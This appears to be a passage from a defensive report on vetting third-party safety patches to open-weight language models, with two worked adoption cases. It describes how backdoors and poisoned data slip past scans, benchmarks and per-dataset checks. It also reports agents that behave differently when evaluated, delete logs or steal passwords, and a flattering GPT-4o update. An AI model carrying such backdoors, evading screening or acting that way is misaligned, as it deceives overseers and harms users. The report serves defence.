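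The original model is also one of the tools. It can pass on any backdoor of its own, and if it or a modified copy wrote the training data, it can also affect the patch through that data. Anthropic found that a model can pass on a preference, or even misalignment, through data that looks harmless, such as lists of numbers, if the model trained on the data has the same base. DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers for both MAI-DS-R1 and RealSafe-R1. MAI-DS-R1 is a version of R1 itself, so an altered copy of R1 could have affected it this way. The RealSafe models started from smaller models with Qwen and Llama bases, so they should not be exposed to this particular risk. A good recipe therefore identifies the exact model that wrote the data and lets the adopter regenerate the data with a verified copy.

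### Poisoned data in an honest recipe

Even with honest tools, a rebuild reproduces any backdoor that came from poisoned data, such as the examples Wu and colleagues made. Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit for OPEN-1B. An audit shows exactly which data a model's biases could have come from, though it doesn't remove them. It can also expose a publisher who trained on undisclosed data.

This still helps, because people can read training examples but not weights. At one minute per example, a reader would need about 250 hours for 15,000 examples, which is feasible for a company. Reading the 460,000 examples behind *MAI-DS-R1* would take one person nearly four working years, even if all of them were public, so a patch that large would need automated screening.

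However, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing clean, contrasting examples into poisoned data can produce a backdoor that barely appears when a model is trained on the poisoned examples alone. An adopter who checks each dataset separately, or even trains a test model on each one, could therefore miss a backdoor that appears only after training on the publisher's full mixture.

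With the recipe, but not with the weights alone, the adopter can retrain the patch without one of its data sources and compare the result with the full version, both in behaviour and weight by weight. If leaving out one small dataset removes an odd response or a strong, unexplained change in a few matrices, the adopter knows to inspect that dataset. Testing each source requires another training run, and the adopter should repeat some runs with different seeds to learn how much the results vary by chance. A backdoor with a secret trigger could still go undetected in the behavioural comparison.

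## What evidence to demand before adopting a patched model

Even an exact rebuild can reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned data, so no single check can show that a patched model deserves trust. An adopter has to combine several. To choose them, it helps to split "this patch can be trusted" into four claims:

- Origin: the files are the ones the publisher released.
- Content: the model is the original plus the declared change and nothing else.
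- Safeguards: the patched model protects at least as well as the original.
- Hidden behaviour: the model hides nothing that matters in the adopter's use.

Some of these claims can be true of a release while others are false. For example, a patch trained on a poisoned public dataset can be genuine, match its description and make the model good at refusing harmful requests, but still contain a backdoor.

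Good evidence for one claim can make another less important. An adopter who recomputes a rank-one edit from its formula doesn't need to know who uploaded the file. Such an edit also leaves little room for hidden behaviour, provided the original model is clean.

The claim about hidden behaviour covers only behaviour that matters in the adopter's use, because nobody can show that a model with billions of weights has no hidden behaviour. The adopter can therefore also change the use, for example by denying a chatbot access to passwords so that a backdoor can't steal them.

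### Which evidence supports which claim

The costs in this table are rough estimates for a model of about eight billion parameters.

| Evidence | Claim | What it can't show | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hashes and a signature | Origin | Whether the signed files are any good | Minutes |
| Weight difference from the original | Content | What a full retraining does, or faults both models share | Minutes to hours |
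| Rebuild from the recipe | Content | Poisoned data or a compromised original | Minutes for a direct edit, hours to days for training |
| Safety tests of both models on the same prompts | Safeguards | Failures on other kinds of prompt | A day or more, mostly spent reading answers |
| Scan for triggers | Hidden behaviour | Backdoors of a kind the scanner wasn't built for | Minutes to a day of computing |
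| Reading the training data | Hidden behaviour | Poison that looks harmless | About 250 hours for 15,000 examples |
| Trial run with every action logged | Hidden behaviour | Triggers that nobody sends during the trial | Several days |

Evidence about a patch's origin and content is easy to gather and, for a small patch, close to conclusive, while evidence about hidden behaviour takes more work and is weaker. An adopter who worries about backdoors will therefore often do better to insist on a small patch with a full recipe than to ask for more scans of a large, unexplained one.

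Publishers mostly advertise safety scores, which measure only how well a model's safeguards work. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, security guidance written by the OWASP GenAI Security Project community, describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model to score well on safety benchmarks and respond to narrow triggers, then relies on people trusting the scores. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into a model, and it behaved much like this. OWASP recommends that adopters test a candidate model by attacking it in the use they plan for it, because a publisher can tune a model to pass published tests.

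### Who should produce the evidence

Only the publisher can supply the exact recipe, the training data and the list of changed matrices. It already has them, so sharing them takes little effort unless the data is confidential. An adopter can begin by checking whether the model card states the task, the training method, the dataset and anything about safety. Han and Takahashi used these four yes-or-no questions to screen roughly 1,300 model cards.

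A well-documented model can still be a poor one. Aegis passed that selection but scored far below Meta's instruct model on safety. The answers tell an adopter what to check, and if the model card omits them, the adopter has nothing to compare the weights with.

An independent auditor is most useful for work that is too expensive for every adopter to repeat, or that involves data the publisher won't release. For example, an auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the examples that Microsoft developed internally for *MAI-DS-R1*. One audit can serve thousands of adopters if the report gives the hashes of the files tested. Someone other than the publisher should choose the tests.

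The adopter has to run the final safety tests. Nobody else knows which system prompt, quantisation format and tools the model will have, and all of these can change the results.

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published advice on AI supply chains with seven agencies from other countries. They recommend putting security requirements and audit rights into contracts with suppliers. That is good advice for a company buying a hardened model from a vendor such as Alice or Scale AI. Someone who downloads a free patch from an anonymous account has no contract, so they must rely on the evidence in the release and whatever they can find out themselves.

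### How much to demand

Some demands are reasonable for any use, including a small internal tool:

- The weights are in safetensors format, and nobody has to run the publisher's code.
- The tokenizer, configuration and chat template come from the original developer, or somebody has read every changed line.
- The publisher names the exact original model and describes the change, and the weight difference agrees with the description.
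- The version that will run does at least as well as the original on harmful prompts, and doesn't refuse many more harmless ones.

One person could probably check all this in a day or two for a patch to a small model. If the weights don't match the description and the publisher can't explain why, the adopter should reject the patch no matter how good its scores are.

A model that serves the public, handles personal data or talks to people in distress needs more evidence. The publisher should be an identifiable organisation that answers questions and announces faults. Someone independent of the publisher should have read or screened the training data and repeated the safety tests. The test results should be broken down by topic and language. A trigger scan is also worth running, though a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no triggers.

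If the model can take actions such as running commands or sending messages, the adopter should be able to rebuild the patch or recompute it from a formula. They should also log every tool call in a trial and limit what the model can access. If the publisher won't release a recipe for the patch, the adopter has to treat the model as untrusted software.

A rough calculation shows why the stakes matter so much. Suppose b is the chance that a patch has a backdoor, s is the share of backdoors a scan catches, and L is the loss if one goes into use. The scan then prevents an expected loss of

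b × s × L

If b is 1 in 1,000 and s is 44%, as in the earlier example where the scanner could not detect half of all backdoors, the scan is worth about $9 when the possible loss is $20,000 and $2,200 when it is $5 million. Nobody knows b, so these figures are useful only for comparing options.

If keeping valuable passwords away from the model cuts the possible loss from $5 million to $50,000, the expected loss falls by $4,950, more than twice what the scan saves. Restricting access also limits the damage from backdoors that no scanner can find and from ordinary mistakes.

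### Where official advice fits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, make many of the same demands in their supply-chain advice. They ask organisations to check hashes and signatures, use file formats that can't run code, and obtain a list of the data and components behind a model. They also recommend reproducible builds, regular testing, and a registry of the exact model versions that have been tested and approved.

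The agencies link the deliberate attacks on data and models to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. This gives adopters and auditors common names, such as "backdoor poisoning", for what they are testing. But the agencies set no pass mark and leave each organisation to decide which measures come first.

They also suggest pruning, compression and fine-tuning to reduce the risk from malicious changes, because altering the weights can break up malware hidden in them. However, Egashira, Gloaguen and their colleagues showed that each of these steps can also activate a backdoor designed for it. An adopter who follows this advice should finish altering the model before running the final safety tests.

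OWASP's newer list of the main risks to language-model applications, from September 2026, ranks excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe) third, supply chains fourth, and poisoned data and models fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for this edition. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises people to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to enforce limits on what it can access and do. His advice fits the evidence on backdoors, because such limits work whether or not anyone has found the trigger.

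### Alternatives to adopting the patch

An adopter can often get a patch's benefits without running the publisher's files. For a direct weight edit, it is usually best to apply the publisher's recipe to a verified copy of the original model. This takes minutes for a small model, and the adopter then knows where the weights came from and how they were changed. The adopter still depends on the publisher's choice of prompts and has to repeat the safety tests. Recreating a trained patch takes more compute, and any poisoned training data will be used again.

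If applying the recipe isn't practical, a detachable adapter is better than a merged checkpoint. The adopter can verify the original model separately, switch the adapter on and off to compare answers, and remove it within minutes. An adapter can still carry a backdoor, and OWASP lists malicious adapters among its supply-chain risks. OWASP also notes that some serving programs, including vLLM, can download an adapter and apply it to a model that is already running. Operators should turn that feature off because it could load an adapter nobody has tested.

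When the problem is harmful text, the safest choice is often to put a separate filter around the original model. The filter reads each request and answer and allows or blocks it. If the filter has no tools or network access and can return only that verdict, a backdoor in it can only block harmless text or let through something the original model would have written anyway. A backdoor in a patched model can do much more, because the model writes the answer.

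*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily switch off such filters. This is a serious problem for a developer trying to prevent misuse by strangers, but it hardly matters to a clinic that runs the model on its own server, since patients can't access the filter's settings. The bigger weakness for an adopter is accuracy, since a guard model can do far worse on new prompts than on public ones. A filter also delays every answer.

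Changing the system prompt takes even less effort. In the PsychoSafe experiments, instructions alone made the original model refuse more unsafe prompts, but also more safe ones. An adopter should try this before looking for a patch, if only to learn how much a patch adds beyond the instructions.

The last option is to wait for the original developer to release a safer version, which avoids adding another party to trust. Casper and colleagues argue that models which pass through many hands are more exposed to a single actor who adds a backdoor, and make it harder to tell who is responsible for harm. But the developer may never fix the problem. Waiting makes sense for an adopter who hasn't launched anything yet. Someone already running a model that gives dangerous answers needs a filter in the meantime or should take the service down.

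### Limiting what a doubtful model can do

Some doubt will remain about almost any patch that involves training, but the adopter can limit the harm from a hidden behaviour by restricting what the model can access. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, describe how a model with tools can go beyond writing something harmful and open files, collect passwords, run code or move money before a person can step in.

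On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is strict for 2026, when many companies let agents work on their main products, but it is a sensible default for a model whose weights come from a third party.

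An agent that installs security updates and can write to any file illustrates the danger of broad permissions. If someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A backdoored model could misuse the same permissions without a user asking.

Most of the measures they recommend are ordinary computer security:

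- Give the agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs.
- Run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a short list of approved tools.
- Keep its logs where it can't change them.
- Require a person's approval for important actions.
- Start with little access and extend it gradually.

Blocking a patched model's outgoing connections by default is probably the most useful added safeguard, because an attacker gains little from stolen data they can't receive. The block also has to cover less obvious routes for leaking data, such as links that a chatbot's user clicks and package requests made by a coding agent.

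Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Reviewers can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they will struggle to spot one subtle flaw in 500 lines of plausible code, and they stop reading carefully when nearly every request is harmless. Approval works best for a small number of actions that are easy to understand and hard to undo.

The adopter also needs a way to undo a patch. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. When people found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b because it doesn't control the copies. The publisher of a bad patch can't withdraw it from an adopter's server either, so the adopter should keep the verified original and the last approved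 version ready to load, and decide in advance who can make the switch.

Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the patched one did. Stolen passwords still work until somebody changes them, and insecure code stays in the product. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, therefore treats the tools, logs and data around an agent as part of a safe shutdown. Adopters can prepare by recording the model's hash with every answer, file and action it produces, so that if a fault comes to light six months later, they can find everything that needs checking. Restoring the original also brings back whatever weakness the patch fixed, so a filter should be ready to guard against it.

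### What the law requires of people who modify models

Adopters in the European Union usually can't rely on the law to give them this evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but most people who publish patches don't count as providers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

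The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²², and the threshold is higher for larger models. The usual estimate for the computation in a fine-tune is

6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest RealSafe model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 15,000 examples. If each example had about 2,000 tokens and training passed over them once, it would take about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly 6,000 times below even the lowest threshold. On the same assumptions, training Microsoft's 671-billion-parameter model on its 460,000 examples would take about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, a ninth of that threshold. The Microsoft figure is an overestimate because DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

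Computation is a poor measure of how much a patch can change a model's safety. Deleting a model's refusal direction takes minutes and can make it comply with most harmful requests. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle still treat such a change as significant. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

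Even a publisher that crosses the threshold may have few duties to adopters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the publisher's duties would cover only the modification. It wouldn't have to provide technical documentation if it released the model under a free and open-source licence and the model posed no systemic risk. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but these contain far less detail than a training recipe. Adopters therefore have to ask for the evidence themselves. An adopter who applies a small patch to its own copy of a model is very unlikely to become a provider of that model, although it may have separate duties for the system it builds.

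### A public chatbot for a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, appointments and common symptoms. It is considering an eight-billion-parameter model with a third-party patch. The publisher, a small company, says the patch makes answers about medicines and self-harm safer. It provides a merged checkpoint, a short description of its data and excellent benchmark scores.

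The safeguards matter most here. If they fail, the chatbot could give a patient dangerous advice, or it could turn away someone who needs help, as Wu and colleagues' poisoned models did. The clinic's staff should write test prompts in the languages its patients use, with a harmless counterpart for each dangerous request. If the model handles 600 varied crisis messages without a harmful answer, its failure rate on such messages is probably below 0.5%. If the clinic receives 100 crisis messages a month, a 0.5% rate would still mean about one harmful answer every two months. Sending a fixed reply with an emergency number whenever a separate filter detects a crisis would reduce the risk further.

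A backdoor could also make the patched model recommend one company's drug or insert links to a fraudulent pharmacy. The clinic can remove every link that doesn't lead to an approved site, and compare the patched model's answers with the original's for each common medicine. Patients will type private details into the chat, so the server should block all outgoing connections from the model.

The clinic should first test the original model with a good system prompt and a filter. If that setup performs about as well as the patched model, the clinic has no reason to trust another company. If the patched model is clearly better, the clinic should ask the publisher for the patch as an adapter, along with the training data, and have somebody independent examine both. If the publisher refuses, the clinic should turn down the merged checkpoint.

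The decision changes if the clinic later lets the chatbot book appointments. The agencies' guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The clinic's booking tool should show the model only free times and the current patient's appointments. Ordinary software, not the model, should check who the patient is.

### A coding agent with shell access

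A software company wants an agent that can read its code, run commands and propose changes. It is considering an adapter that protects against malicious instructions hidden in files, like the ALICE adapter that stopped nearly all such attacks in its publisher's test. But the agent will read code from strangers, and an attacker who knew a trigger could put it in that code.

Hidden behaviour is therefore the main concern, and making a backdoor less reliable doesn't help much. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, further training reduced one password-stealing backdoor to a 7% success rate. If the trigger appeared in 50 places and each worked independently, the chance of at least one theft would be

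1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

Taking the passwords out of the agent's reach reduces what it can steal to nothing, whatever the success rate.

The company should insist on the full recipe and have its own staff or an auditor rebuild the adapter. The agent should work on a copy of the code in a sandbox that the company deletes after each task. It should get packages from an internal mirror and have no access to the live product. The company can also leave fake passwords in the sandbox. They have no legitimate use, so any attempt to use them is a strong sign of trouble. The trial should resemble real work as closely as possible, since the agencies warn that some agents behave differently when evaluated.

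The sandbox can't contain the code the agent writes, because that code leaves the sandbox as soon as somebody merges it into the product. A backdoor that inserts security flaws could therefore damage the product long after the agent has stopped running. A person should review every change, a separate tool should scan it for known flaws, and a second engineer should read anything that handles logins, payments or encryption. The company may reasonably decide not to use the patched model at all for those parts of the product.

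If the publisher won't release a recipe, the company should run the unpatched original in the same sandbox. More injection attacks would succeed, but the sandbox would contain no passwords and have no open connection, and the company would have one fewer party to trust. The company could start with an internal tool that handles no customer data, and give the agent more access only after several months without an unexplained action in the logs.
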